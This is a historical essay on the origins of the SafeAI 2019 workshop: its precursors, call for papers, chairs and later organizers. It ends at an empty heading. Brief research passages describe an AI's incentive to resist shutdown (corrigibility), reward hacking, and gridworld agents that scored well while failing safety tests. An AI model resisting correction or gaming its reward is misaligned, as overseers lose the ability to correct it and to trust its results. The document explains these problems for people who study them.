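# The founding of the SafeAI workshop at AAAI 2019 and its original organizers

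## AI safety meetings before 2019 and the place of SafeAI at AAAI-19

SafeAI 2019, the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety, was a one-day meeting on how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It took place in Honolulu, Hawaii, on 27 January 2019 as part of AAAI-19, the 33rd conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Its five chairs were Huáscar Espinoza of the French research institute CEA LIST, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, Xiaowei Huang of the University of Liverpool, José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. They also edited the papers and put them online a week before the meeting as *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019).

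### Workshops, chairs and proceedings

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences. Large conferences such as AAAI also hold workshops alongside their main program, which are small meetings, usually a day long, on a single subject. A group of researchers proposes a workshop and, if the conference accepts it, chairs it.

In its call for workshop proposals for the 2027 conference, AAAI (2026) asks for about two pages on the subject, the reasons for taking it up now, the format and the organizers' experience. It prefers three or four organizers with differing perspectives, discourages teams of more than five, and considers subjects that already have regular meetings unsuitable. AAAI may have applied different rules in 2018, but IJCAI (2019) had similar ones for a comparable conference, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. It weighed how distinct the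 proposed workshops were from one another, attendance at earlier editions and the organizers' experience, and it could ask proposers with overlapping subjects to merge.

A conference that accepts a workshop provides the rooms, logistics and some general publicity. The workshop's chairs set up a website, write and circulate a call for papers, invite speakers and set the schedule. They also recruit a program committee, a larger group of researchers who read the submissions and advise on which to accept. Workshop websites usually name both groups, so later readers can confuse them, but a committee member may have only reviewed two or three papers.

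A workshop's proceedings, the published volume of its papers, matter to researchers because other people can find and cite the papers, and because employers and funders count them. Erwin Schoitsch, who oversaw the workshops at SAFECOMP, a European safety conference, wrote in its *Conference Program and Practical Information* (2018) that the workshops had become more attractive once they had their own proceedings. Reviewing also became stricter, because the publisher, Springer, wanted at least three independent reviewers for each paper. The organizers of SafeML, an AI safety workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations in May 2019, told authors to expect "no formal published proceedings". SafeAI's chairs chose to publish their workshop's papers in CEUR-WS, a free online series for computer science workshops.

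### Two communities with one word

By 2018 two groups of researchers were using the word "safety" about AI, and they had learned it in different places.

Safety engineering, the older of the two fields, is the work of showing that aircraft, cars, medical devices and industrial plants are acceptably safe. Engineers identify hazards (ways a system could hurt someone), estimate how likely and severe each one is, and gather evidence that the remaining risk is tolerable. In some industries an outside authority has to agree before anyone may use the system. Uma Ferrell, a keynote speaker at the SAFECOMP conference in 2018, did this kind of work for the US Federal Aviation Administration as a designated engineering representative for software and airborne electronics. Engineers often write an assurance case, a structured argument that ties each claim about a system's safety to evidence. A workshop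 on assurance cases met for the sixth time at SAFECOMP that year.

This way of working assumes that engineers can specify what a system should do and then check the system against the specification. Both steps are harder with machine learning, because the system learns its behavior from data and its developers often cannot explain a given output. Engineers had started to meet about this problem before SafeAI. In July 2018, for example, ICML's *DISE1*, a joint workshop of three AI conferences in Stockholm, covered deep learning in safety-critical engineering. The problem has occupied the field ever since. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, wrote that AI adds to the pressure on safety engineers to rethink the boundaries of their discipline.

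The other community formed around the goals and long-term risks of advanced AI. It worries mainly about systems that work exactly as built but still do harm, because the goal their makers gave them differs from what the makers wanted. Researchers use the term "value alignment" for the task of preventing this. Many of them are thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks rather than just one application.

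A workshop on AI, ethics and society, held on 13 February 2016 at that year's AAAI conference, gives a good picture of this group. Conn (2016) reported on it in *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The most contested talk was by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, on why the "technological singularity", a runaway growth in intelligence set off by machines able to improve themselves, might never happen. Walsh argued that people have not become faster at learning over the centuries, despite knowing more, and that there was no reason to expect machines to do so. Even if they did, each generation might improve less than the one before. Walsh still expected superintelligent systems, and worried about autonomous weapons and lost jobs. Members of the audience objected out loud. The physicist Max Tegmark observed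 that the two sides were compatible, since one held that a singularity might not happen and the other that it might. He said that this uncertainty made it wise to do the research and plan ahead.

The afternoon was more technical. Eleven holders of Future of Life Institute grants, including Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Jacob Steinhardt and Francesca Rossi, presented work on subjects from value alignment to safety constraints. Most of this work concerned future systems, but Fuxin Li and Benjamin Rubinstein worked on nearer-term problems. Li showed how changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make recognition software misidentify it, and Rubinstein studied how small changes to one face can lead a system to mistake it for another. A closing panel debated misuse, hacking and whether an AI should be able to feel pain with the audience. Conn does not mention certification, standards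 or hazard analysis, which are routine work for safety engineers.

### WAISE 2018

The First International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE 2018) was an attempt to bring the two communities together, and Espinoza helped to run it four months before SafeAI. It met on 18 September 2018 in Västerås, Sweden, at a safety engineers' conference, the International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security (SAFECOMP). A European technical committee on industrial computing had founded SAFECOMP in 1979. WAISE was one of two new workshops among the five at SAFECOMP in 2018.

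Four people organized it: Espinoza, Orlando Avila-García of the technology company Atos in Spain, Rob Alexander of the University of York and Andreas Theodorou of the University of Bath. Espinoza was the contact for questions and the only one of the four who was also a chair of SafeAI 2019. Alexander sent the call for papers to SystemSafety, a mailing list for safety specialists, on 26 March 2018 (Alexander 2018, *Call for Papers*). Faria, a program committee member whom the organizers had asked to publicize the workshop, forwarded the call to the same list ten days later (Faria 2018, *WAISE 2018*).

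Above the organizers stood a steering committee of six, which drew on both communities:

- Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of a standard AI textbook
- Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI
- Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who had sat on the closing panel at AAAI in 2016
- Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles
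- Raja Chatila of Sorbonne University
- Nozha Boujemaa of the French institutes DATAIA and INRIA

None of the six became a chair of SafeAI.

The organizers saw work on AI safety as ranging from pure theory, by which they meant moral philosophy and ethics, to pure engineering practice. They held that safe machines needed both, covering how to create, test, deploy and operate AI systems as well as broader questions of strategy, ethics and policy. Their reasons were mostly about engineering. AI was taking people out of the control loop, the cycle of sensing and acting by which someone steers a machine. Machine learning was also replacing systems that engineers modeled and programmed step by step with statistical models that were hard to inspect. They thought these two changes together were particularly hard to handle in autonomous vehicles, assistive robots and factory robots that work beside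 people, so existing safety engineering and legal mechanisms needed another look.

That is a good case for changing engineering practice but a weaker one for philosophy, whose contribution the organizers asserted more than they explained. Their list of 29 topics is more helpful on this point. It included engineering subjects such as certification, runtime monitoring, and continuous verification and validation (checking that a system meets its specification and that the specification suits its purpose). It also included alignment subjects such as value alignment and reward hacking, in which a learning system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. SafeAI's chairs later reused part of this wording.

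SAFECOMP's schedule for the day listed a keynote by Koopman on the technical and social issues of autonomous vehicle safety, an invited talk by François Terrier on qualifying machine learning components for safety-critical use, and 17 papers in six sessions. Each session closed with a debate panel, for which the organizers had named discussants. Automated driving was the main topic, with two full sessions. John Bragg and Ibrahim Habli applied a standard question from safety engineering to an AI method, asking what "acceptably safe" could mean for reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. Vahid Behzadan, Arslan Munir and Yampolskiy proposed modeling failures of AI and AGI as mental disorders. Alexandre Moreira Nascimento and eight co-authors wrote about how the mindsets of AI and system safety specialists differ and how that affects the safety of autonomous vehicles.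 Espinoza was the discussant for that session.

### The program in which SafeAI found a place

WAISE had brought alignment topics to a conference of safety engineers, and SafeAI took the combined subject to a conference of AI researchers. Gleirscher (2018) also circulated SafeAI's call for papers to engineers on the SystemSafety list on 24 October, in a post titled *CfP*.

AAAI-19 ran from 27 January to 1 February at the Hilton Hawaiian Village hotel in Honolulu, with workshops on the first two days. AAAI announced 16 workshops. *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference* (Barash, Castillo-Effen et al., 2019), published in the association's magazine, also gives the number as 16, although its online abstract gives 15. Each workshop was generally limited to between 25 and 65 participants. Attendance was usually by invitation, though most workshops were also open to other registrants.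 The subjects included health, video games, recommender systems, dialogue systems and a robotics competition. SafeAI was number four on the list.

Two other workshops at AAAI-19 covered subjects close to SafeAI's. One, on AI for cyber security, concentrated that year on attacks against machine learning systems, such as planting false examples in their training data. The other was Engineering Dependable and Secure Machine Learning Systems, chaired by Eitan Farchi of IBM Research and Onn Shehory of Bar Ilan University. Farchi and Shehory started from the problem that the usual ways of establishing software quality, such as measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised, lose most of their meaning when a program's behavior comes from training. They wanted new methods for testing and securing such systems, and invited specialists in machine learning, software engineering, security and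 game theory. Their topics did not include ethics, law, value alignment or AGI. Their workshop had also met at the previous conference, on 3 February 2018, when AAAI had no workshop on AI safety or on ethics.

AI ethics already had its own conference. The second AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), run jointly with the Association for Computing Machinery, held its main program in the same hotel on 27 and 28 January, so anyone who spent the Sunday at SafeAI missed half of it. Its four program chairs came from computer science, law, philosophy and economics. The *Program Guide* (2019) listed sessions on algorithmic fairness, explanations, lethal autonomous weapons, rights and principles, and AI for social good, which offered little help with engineering problems such as verifying a braking system. A modest share of the program dealt with alignment. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and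 Gillian Hadfield presented a paper comparing it to the problem of incomplete contracts, and Anca Dragan gave an invited talk on how people and AI systems might work out the system's objective together. Hernández-Orallo, one of SafeAI's chairs, co-wrote a paper presented at AIES on AI as an extension of the human mind.

An AI researcher in Honolulu could therefore hear about the reliability of machine learning at one event and about its ethics at another. SafeAI was the only event on the program that set out to treat engineering assurance, ethics and the long-term risks of general AI as one problem. It overlapped with other events on some individual topics, such as attacks on machine learning, which had a session at SafeAI and were also covered at the cyber security workshop.

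We can infer from the programs that the chairs saw this gap and meant to fill it, but their call mentioned neither AIES nor the dependable-systems workshop. The closest thing to a stated motive came four days after the meeting from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that had co-organized it. CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) explained that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give good safety research a place to be published. This fits the inference, but it concerns AI research as a whole and does not compare SafeAI with the other events in Honolulu.

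Four of the five SafeAI chairs were also on the organizing committee of their next workshop, *AISafety 2019*, held at IJCAI in August 2019. In its call, the committee wrote that the foundations of traditional safety engineering were inadequate for machine learning systems acting in the physical world, and that the safety problems of present-day systems had to be considered together with those of future systems, up to AGI. When SafeAI returned in February 2020, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) warned the audience in *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* that, with so many perspectives in the room, almost any paper would seem to have missed something important. They asked for constructive criticism and added that the AI safety community "must be voraciously interdisciplinary if it is to be useful".

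## The call for papers and the purpose it stated

The call for papers is the fullest statement of what SafeAI's chairs wanted from the workshop. SafeAI posted it on EasyChair, a website that many conferences use to collect and review submissions. An almost identical version on AAAI's page for its 2019 workshops also described the planned format of the day.

### The opening argument

The chairs began by claiming that safety in AI "should not be an option, but a design principle", meaning that engineers should plan for it from the start. They then explained that this is hard because levels of safety, ethical standards and degrees of liability vary, so designers face trade-offs.

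The makers of a delivery robot, for example, can reduce the risk of hitting pedestrians on a sidewalk by making the robot slower and less useful. But they can't measure how much risk to pedestrians is acceptable, or who should pay when the robot hits someone. The chairs concluded that people can analyze such choices only by considering technology and ethics together as part of the engineering problem, and by considering both theory and practice.

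Their reasons don't support a word as strong as "only". In aviation, regulators set safety requirements and engineers design to meet them, without having to settle the ethics themselves. The argument is more convincing where nobody has set such requirements, because the designers then make the ethical choice whether they mean to or not.

The chairs wanted this approach to cover systems for a single application as well as more general ones, which they thought could bring unanticipated risks. They also named four divides to bridge: between short-term and long-term issues, idealistic and pragmatic solutions, operational and policy issues, and industry and academia. They did not say what they counted as "idealistic". Their summary of the workshop, which Barash and colleagues published in AAAI's magazine later in 2019, used the milder phrase "theoretical approaches" instead. The change may have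 been only editorial, since the calls for SafeAI 2020 and 2022 both kept "idealistic".

### Eight questions

The chairs followed the argument with eight questions. They asked how well existing methods for making AI and machine learning safe were working and where the gaps were. They asked how to engineer trustworthy software architectures, how to make AI systems "more ethically aligned", and what safety engineering human-machine interaction required. They also asked what industry had learned, how to evaluate systems by their risks and vulnerabilities, and how to develop new paradigms for the field. The last question was how safety depends on a system's capability and generality (the range of tasks it can handle), and on trade-offs with performance.

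None of the eight questions mentioned law or policy, but the chairs then said the workshop would consider AI and safety engineering "jointly with the ethical and legal issues". In the same sentence they called it "the proposed workshop", even though AAAI had already accepted it, so the wording probably came from their proposal. The phrase was still in the call three years later.

### Eighteen topics

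The chairs also invited papers on 18 topics. Six came from engineering practice: system architectures, verification and validation, monitoring and adapting a system while it runs, the effect of uncertainty, safe interaction between people and machines, and experience with safety-critical systems in fields such as health and robotics. The chairs asked for "continuous" verification and validation, presumably because a system that keeps learning may behave differently after testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) still organizes part of its research agenda around verification and validation.

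Three topics concerned institutions: accountability and liability, safety standards and certification, and education about AI safety.

The remaining nine were about how AI systems go wrong and how people can test, understand or stop them. Four of them correspond to problems that Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had described two years earlier:

- **Negative side effects:** the system does damage that its objective does not take into account, such as knocking things over on the way to its goal.
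- **Reward hacking:** the system scores well in an unintended way.
- **Scalable oversight:** people need to supervise a system even though checking its work every time would cost too much.
- **Distributional shift:** the system meets conditions that differ from those in its training.

Amodei and colleagues listed a fifth problem, safe exploration, which concerns how a system can avoid doing harm while it learns by trial and error. The WAISE organizers had included it in their call, but SafeAI's chairs left it out of theirs.

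Some topics paired a standard term with a less familiar one that the chairs did not define. They listed distributional shift with "confidence" and "self-esteem", probably meaning a system's estimate of its own reliability, which can be badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions. They listed "loss of values" with catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it has learned when it trains on something new, apparently because a system could lose safe behavior in the same way. Another topic was transparency, or whether a system can explain and criticize its own decisions.

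The last three topics were corrigibility and interruptibility, the safety of AGI "and the role of generality", and evaluation platforms.

A corrigible system is one that lets its makers correct it. *New paper* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, announced the paper that introduced the idea. A system with almost any goal will achieve less of it once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. The researchers looked for a way to make a system shut down safely at the press of a button without giving it an incentive to block the button or to cause someone to press it. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

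Researchers are still working on the problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes ranking a system's objectives so that deference to people always outweighs its task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that a system never encourage its own shutdown, because doing so might be desirable when the system's actions would lead to catastrophe.

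Interruptibility is narrower. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) defines it as people's ability to interrupt a system and override its actions at any time. Bengio and colleagues included it among their ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* is also an example of an evaluation platform. It is a set of simple simulated environments, each testing for a particular safety problem. The researchers tried two learning algorithms in them. Both learned to score well on the reward they received, but failed the tests in which that reward did not capture everything the designers wanted.

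### Comparison with the WAISE call

Most of SafeAI's 18 topics came from the WAISE call that Faria had forwarded. Ten match WAISE topics word for word and appear in the same order. Five more are WAISE topics with small changes, including one that combines two WAISE topics.

| WAISE 2018 | SafeAI 2019 |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty in AI | Effect of uncertainty in AI safety |
| Avoiding negative side effects | Avoiding negative side effects in AI-based systems |
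| Runtime monitoring and (self-)adaptation for AI safety | Runtime monitoring and (self-)adaptation of AI safety |
| Safety in AI-based system architectures: safety by design | Safety in AI-based system architectures |
| Continuous Verification and Validation (V&V) of safety properties; AI-based system predictability | Continuous V&V and predictability of AI safety properties |

The only three new topics were corrigibility and interruptibility, AGI and generality, and evaluation platforms. However, a workshop on AI and ethics at AAAI's 2015 conference had already accepted the corrigibility paper that MIRI announced.

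The opening argument also has a precedent in the WAISE call, whose organizers had mentioned levels of safety, ethical standards and liability together. They had also explained why machine learning makes safety harder. SafeAI's chairs left that explanation out, perhaps because they thought AI researchers did not need it.

The chairs dropped 13 of the 29 WAISE topics. Seven were mainly technical:

- safe machine learning and meta-learning (learning how to learn)
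- safety constraints and rules in decision-making
- model-based engineering
- the alignment of goals
- risk assessment
- simulation for safe exploration
- the use of AI in safety engineering itself

The other six were mostly about ethics:

- ethically aligned design
- machine-readable ethical rules
- value alignment
- the weaponization of AI
- algorithmic bias
- the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one person to save several

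The chairs had argued for judging technology and ethics together, but their list included less ethics than the one they started from. This may be because AIES, the ethics conference in the same hotel, was an obvious place for papers on bias or autonomous weapons, though the chairs did not give this reason. They did not rule these subjects out, since they described the list as open-ended and kept a question about ethical alignment. An invited speaker also discussed value alignment in Honolulu.

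It is harder to establish who wrote the call. Someone clearly worked from the WAISE text, because two groups would be unlikely to come up with a topic like "Confidence, self-esteem and the distributional shift problem" independently. Espinoza is the most likely link, as the only person who organized both workshops, but the WAISE call was public and any of the chairs could have copied it from Alexander's or Faria's post. The overlap also doesn't show who chose what to drop.

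Either Hernández-Orallo or Ó hÉigeartaigh could have suggested two of the new topics, generality and evaluation platforms. Both were among the 17 organizers of AEGAP, a July 2018 workshop in Stockholm on building and evaluating AI with general abilities. Ó hÉigeartaigh also led a workshop on generality and intelligence that October, according to the *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report*. But both topics were common interests in the field, and neither workshop explains why the chairs added corrigibility.

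The names listed on a call may not show who wrote it, because later organizers reused earlier text. The organizers of the IJCAI workshop in August 2019 kept 17 of the 18 topics and replaced the one on uncertainty with explainable AI. They also asked about "bounded morality", a phrase from the WAISE call that SafeAI's chairs had not used, so at least one of the IJCAI organizers probably still had the older text. SafeAI's 2022 call had the same 18 topics, although four of its nine organizers had not been chairs in 2019.

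### Submission and format

Authors could submit a short position paper of two to four pages, a full technical paper of six to eight pages, or a proposal for a technical talk with an abstract of up to one page. The talk option may have suited engineers in industry because it didn't require a paper.

Two or three members of the program committee would review each paper, while WAISE had promised at least three reviewers. Reviewing was single-blind, meaning that only the reviewers' names were hidden, though authors could remove their own names if they wished.

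Submissions were due on 5 November 2018, and AAAI's schedule set 26 November for notifying authors, which left three weeks for reviewing. At least one author of each accepted submission had to attend, and anyone else could come.

The workshop chairs promised a "highly interactive format" with invited talks and thematic sessions. In each session, the presenters would give short pitches and then join a panel to discuss the individual papers and their common issues. Each session would have its own chair, and the workshop chairs also planned to have discussants for the papers. WAISE had used panels and discussants too. This arrangement suited an audience from several fields, since a discussant could explain to engineers why a paper on AGI mattered, or explain to AGI researchers why an engineering paper mattered.

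The call reached the SystemSafety list on 24 October, 12 days before the deadline. A safety engineer who first heard of the workshop there had time to propose a talk or write a position paper, but probably not to do new research. WAISE's call had gone out on the same list eight weeks before its own deadline. Gleirscher, who posted SafeAI's call but did not chair the workshop, was a visiting researcher in high-integrity systems engineering at the University of York, where Alexander taught the same subject.

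### CSER's statement of purpose

The chairs' call was about the content of AI safety research, while CSER saw the workshop as a way to make safety a normal part of AI research and to give good research a place to be published. CSER was also trying to grow the field in other ways. Its late 2018 report, which listed SafeAI among its upcoming events, described exposing students to AI safety research so that they would consider careers in it.

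CSER, a co-organizer, also described the workshop's subject as "AI safety engineering, ethically aligned design, regulation and standards", wording very close to a sentence in the WAISE call. CSER therefore still presented ethically aligned design as part of SafeAI, even though the chairs had removed it from their topics.

Holding the workshop at a major AI conference and opening it to everyone suited the first of CSER's aims. The call did less for the second, because the organizers didn't specify in either version whether papers would appear in published proceedings. By 2022 they were stating that CEUR-WS would publish the papers permanently, and that authors would keep their copyright and could opt out of publishing there.

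## The five chairs and when Richard Mallah joined

Four records from 2018 and 2019 name the same five people as having run SafeAI 2019. SafeAI's call and AAAI's workshop page predate the meeting. The proceedings that Espinoza and colleagues edited went online in January 2019, and the magazine report by Barash and colleagues followed that fall. The five also signed the preface to the proceedings, *The AAAI-19 workshop on artificial intelligence safety* (2019).

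The chairs probably supplied the names for each record, so the records are not independent. But they span about a year, and if the call had left out a sixth chair by mistake, there would have been several chances to add the name later.

It is less clear when the five came together. On a University of Liverpool page, Huang dates the AAAI workshop to August 2018, five months before it met. Huang also dates most of the other SafeAI and AISafety workshops there some months too early, listing the August 2019 workshop at IJCAI, for example, under February 2019. Huang doesn't explain the dates, but they may be when the organizers proposed each workshop or learned it had been accepted. If so, at least some of the five were working on SafeAI before WAISE met in September 2018.

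### The chairs' work before 2019

**Huáscar Espinoza** worked at CEA LIST, an institute of the French atomic energy commission in Gif-sur-Yvette, near Paris. He specialized in certification. According to a biography from the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, he had led the cybersecurity and safety research group at Tecnalia, a Spanish research center, and had experience coordinating EU projects such as OPENCOSS and AMASS.

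Both projects dealt with the cost of showing that a system is safe. Cars, trains and aircraft have different safety standards, so a company that sells the same component to all three industries may have to show that it is safe three times. OPENCOSS worked on a common framework that would let engineers reuse safety evidence from one industry or product in another. Espinoza also led OpenCert, an open-source tool for managing such evidence, and contributed to SysML and MARTE, two standard languages for modeling a system before building it.

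His experience is most relevant to the call's topics of system architectures and of safety standards and certification. Oddly, the WAISE topics that SafeAI's chairs dropped included model-based engineering, the field that uses SysML and MARTE. He has since moved to the Chips Joint Undertaking, an EU body that funds semiconductor research, and was on its staff in 2025.

**Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh** was the executive director of CSER at the University of Cambridge, and the chair whose work was most concerned with policy and long-term risk. In 2018 he and the philosopher Stephen Cave published a paper arguing that it could be dangerous to describe countries and companies as racing to develop AI, because this might encourage developers to cut corners on safety. They also looked for other ways to describe the competition. Their work relates to two divides in the call, between short-term and long-term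 issues and between operational and policy issues.

He is also the most obvious reason CSER counted itself as a co-organizer, since he was the only chair listed at Cambridge in the records. But CSER may have been thinking of Hernández-Orallo too, because it named both men when it described the organizers of the IJCAI workshop, which it sponsored.

**Xiaowei Huang** had worked at the University of New South Wales and at Oxford before moving to Liverpool. His early research was on logic, including computer methods for checking what a group of interacting programs could know or achieve. He then turned to neural networks, and in 2017 he and his colleagues published DLV, one of the first algorithms for verifying such networks.

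DLV deals with tiny changes to an image that can make a network misclassify it. Testing can reveal such failures but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every possible change. In verification, researchers fix a range of changes and ask whether any of them would alter the network's classification. They express this question as logical and arithmetical constraints and give them to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying all of them. Any values it finds give the researchers an example of the failure, and if it can show that none exist, they have a guarantee that no change in that range will alter the classification of that image.

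The guarantee doesn't cover other images or larger changes, and proving it takes a lot of computation. Huang now calls exact verification the "gold standard" but says it does not scale to the networks companies use in their products. By 2018 his group was also adapting software testing to neural networks, including ways to measure how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network. Farchi and Shehory were asking for new methods like these at their own AAAI-19 workshop.

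This work closely matches the call's topic of continuous verification and validation. Huang is still at Liverpool, where he is a professor and, as of 2026, head of artificial intelligence for the School of Computer Science and Informatics. He has co-chaired both workshop series every year since 2019.

**José Hernández-Orallo** was a professor at the Universitat Politècnica de València who studied how to measure intelligence. Test designers usually judge a question's difficulty by how many people get it wrong, which doesn't help much when the test is for a machine. Algorithmic information theory measures a pattern's complexity by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. A short program can print "ab" a thousand times, while a random string of the same length needs a program about as long as the string. Designers can use this measure to estimate a question's difficulty from the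 question itself. His publisher credits him with pioneering the use of the theory in tests for AI, in Cambridge Blog's *Jose Hernandez-Orallo*.

In *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), Hernández-Orallo addressed the wider problem of comparing people, animals and machines. He asked whether psychological tests designed for humans are valid for AI systems, and whether alternatives such as the Turing test or animal cognition tests are any better.

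The last of the call's eight questions, on how capability and generality affect safety, is very close to this research. A chess program can be extremely capable without being general, and people can test it on the one thing it does, but a more general system may face tasks that nobody thought to test. Hernández-Orallo kept working on the question, and he and John Burden presented a paper on generality, capability and control at SafeAI's 2020 meeting.

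He spent the 2017–2018 academic year on sabbatical in Cambridge at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI), according to LCFI's page *José Hernández-Orallo*. He and Ó hÉigeartaigh helped organize AEGAP in July 2018 and presented a paper together at SafeAI. He is now director of research at the centre and on partial leave from Valencia, according to his website, *José Hernández-Orallo*.

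**Mauricio Castillo-Effen**, the only chair from industry, worked for Lockheed Martin's Advanced Technology Laboratories in Arlington, Virginia. *Mauricio C*, an undated professional profile on The Org, lists a doctorate from the University of South Florida, a post as senior researcher in intelligent systems, and teaching positions at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the Universidad Privada Boliviana. He has been head of trustworthy autonomy and AI at Lockheed Martin. The profile also describes him as a Lockheed Martin Fellow who leads work on assurance technologies, which are ways to justify confidence in systems whose failure would be very serious. His background fits the call's question about experience from industry and its topic of AI in safety-critical systems.

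Four of the five chairs worked mainly on verifying, certifying or measuring systems, and the fifth, Ó hÉigeartaigh, worked on policy. None of them was primarily an ethicist or a lawyer, although Hernández-Orallo had a doctorate in logic and philosophy of science. Their backgrounds may be another reason their call had fewer ethics topics than the WAISE call.

### When Mallah joined

Richard Mallah worked at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that had funded many of the speakers at the 2016 AAAI workshop. According to SCAI's *Richard Mallah* (2025), a profile from a conference on AI in Singapore, he led development of risk management systems at the investment company BlackRock during the financial crisis. He has focused on the safety of advanced AI since 2010 and joined the institute in 2014.

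Mallah's name is missing from all four lists for SafeAI 2019. Of the four, the magazine report is the strongest evidence that he was not a chair in Honolulu. It came out after he had begun organizing workshops with four of the five chairs, so they could easily have mentioned him if he had been one.

Mallah first appears with the group at AISafety 2019, an IJCAI workshop that met in Macao on 11 and 12 August. The workshop's call, which had a submission deadline of 18 May, lists him as one of eight people on the organizing committee. The organizers could have added him to the call's web page later, but he had certainly joined by 30 July, when Espinoza, Yu and colleagues (2019) published *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* with him as an editor.

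Mallah joined SafeAI a little later. He was listed as an organizer in the call for its second meeting, which had a November 2019 deadline. He was also one of the eight editors of *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2020)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo et al., 2020).

| Organizer | SafeAI, January 2019 | AISafety, August 2019 | SafeAI, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
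| Huáscar Espinoza | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xiaowei Huang | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| José Hernández-Orallo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mauricio Castillo-Effen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Richard Mallah | No | Yes | Yes |
| Xin Cynthia Chen, University of Hong Kong | No | Yes | Yes |
| Han Yu, Nanyang Technological University | No | Yes | No |
| Freddy Lecue, Thales | No | Yes | No |
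| John McDermid, University of York | No | No | Yes |

Mallah's biography could easily cause confusion about his role. In *Richard Mallah*, the Future of Life Institute wrote that he "co-chairs the recurring SafeAI and AISafety technical safety workshops". This is true, and the institute did not claim that he founded either series. But it gave no starting date, so a reader who knows that SafeAI began in 2019 could assume he was there from the beginning. "Co-chairs" also fits only some years. SafeAI's *Committees*, from a later edition, lists Mallah on the steering committee with Hernández-Orallo, Castillo-Effen and McDermid, and lists four other people, including Huang and Chen, as the organizers.

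Mallah might still have reviewed papers for the first workshop, though that would not make him a founder. The chairs listed the 2019 program committee on the workshop's website, but no copy of the list has turned up.

The following year's list survives in SafeAI's *Organizing Committee*, but it can't fill the gap. It has 47 reviewers, none of whom was also an organizer. It shows how much of the WAISE network SafeAI had taken in by then. The reviewers included five of the six members of the WAISE steering committee, among them Stuart Russell and Philip Koopman, and two of Espinoza's fellow WAISE organizers, Orlando Avila-García and Andreas Theodorou. They also included Faria and Gleirscher, who had circulated the two workshops' calls to safety engineers.

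### The AI Safety Landscape

Mallah joined the group at the workshop in Macao, where it also began a new project, the AI Safety Landscape. The organizers wanted to map the whole field of AI safety: its subfields, what researchers and engineers in each needed, which methods they already had and where the gaps were.

Mallah had done similar work for the Future of Life Institute. In their slides *AI Safety Landscape*, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues listed the institute's map of AI safety research as one of three efforts related to the project. The other two were a body of knowledge from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, based at McDermid's university, and DeepMind's division of safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. Two of the new organizers therefore came from institutions already mapping the field. The group may have recruited them partly for that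 reason, though none of the organizers said so.

The organizers hoped that agreeing on terms and categories would help safety engineers and AI researchers see which problems they shared. They planned to publish a series of workshop reports and perhaps turn them into a formal body of knowledge, a reference work that sets out what practitioners in a field should know.

They devoted the second day in Macao to the project, with invited talks on each part of the proposed map followed by panel discussions. This first meeting had modest goals: a preliminary agreement on the scope of the field, a simple set of top-level categories, and a plan for working with the related efforts.

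A second meeting took place at Bloomberg's offices on 6 February 2020, the day before SafeAI met in New York. The participants expected the map to serve researchers, engineers, regulators and others, and favored an online, interactive tool with different entry points for each group. They weren't sure whether it should be a wiki.

They also discussed whether the map should include AGI. One reason to include it was that some of its safety problems, such as value alignment and explainability, have counterparts in present-day systems. But AGI was still hypothetical, and some of its problems would not arise until much more powerful systems existed, so they might matter less to engineers and regulators in the near term. The chairs' call for SafeAI 2019 had included both kinds of system. A workshop can easily do this by accepting papers on each, but a map has to show how they are related.

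Participants also found problems with the draft categories. Policy and governance were missing, and they asked whether ethics should have its own category. They wanted the social sciences, including psychology and economics, to play an important part. They also suggested that engineers might need a different way of assessing risk for systems with many "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody has thought to look for.

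People from more than a dozen organizations offered to contribute. The organizers planned to release a specification within a couple of months and to meet again at IJCAI 2020 in Japan. At SafeAI the next day, according to the workshop's program, the chairs gave a ten-minute update on the project, and Espinoza chaired a session of related papers. Mallah was the discussant for a different session, on assurance cases for AI systems.

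In 2021 Mallah became executive director of a Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety. According to the Future of Life Institute, he "was drafted" for the post because of his earlier mapping work. By April 2025 he had founded the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, which he directs while still working part-time at the institute.

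## The program in Honolulu

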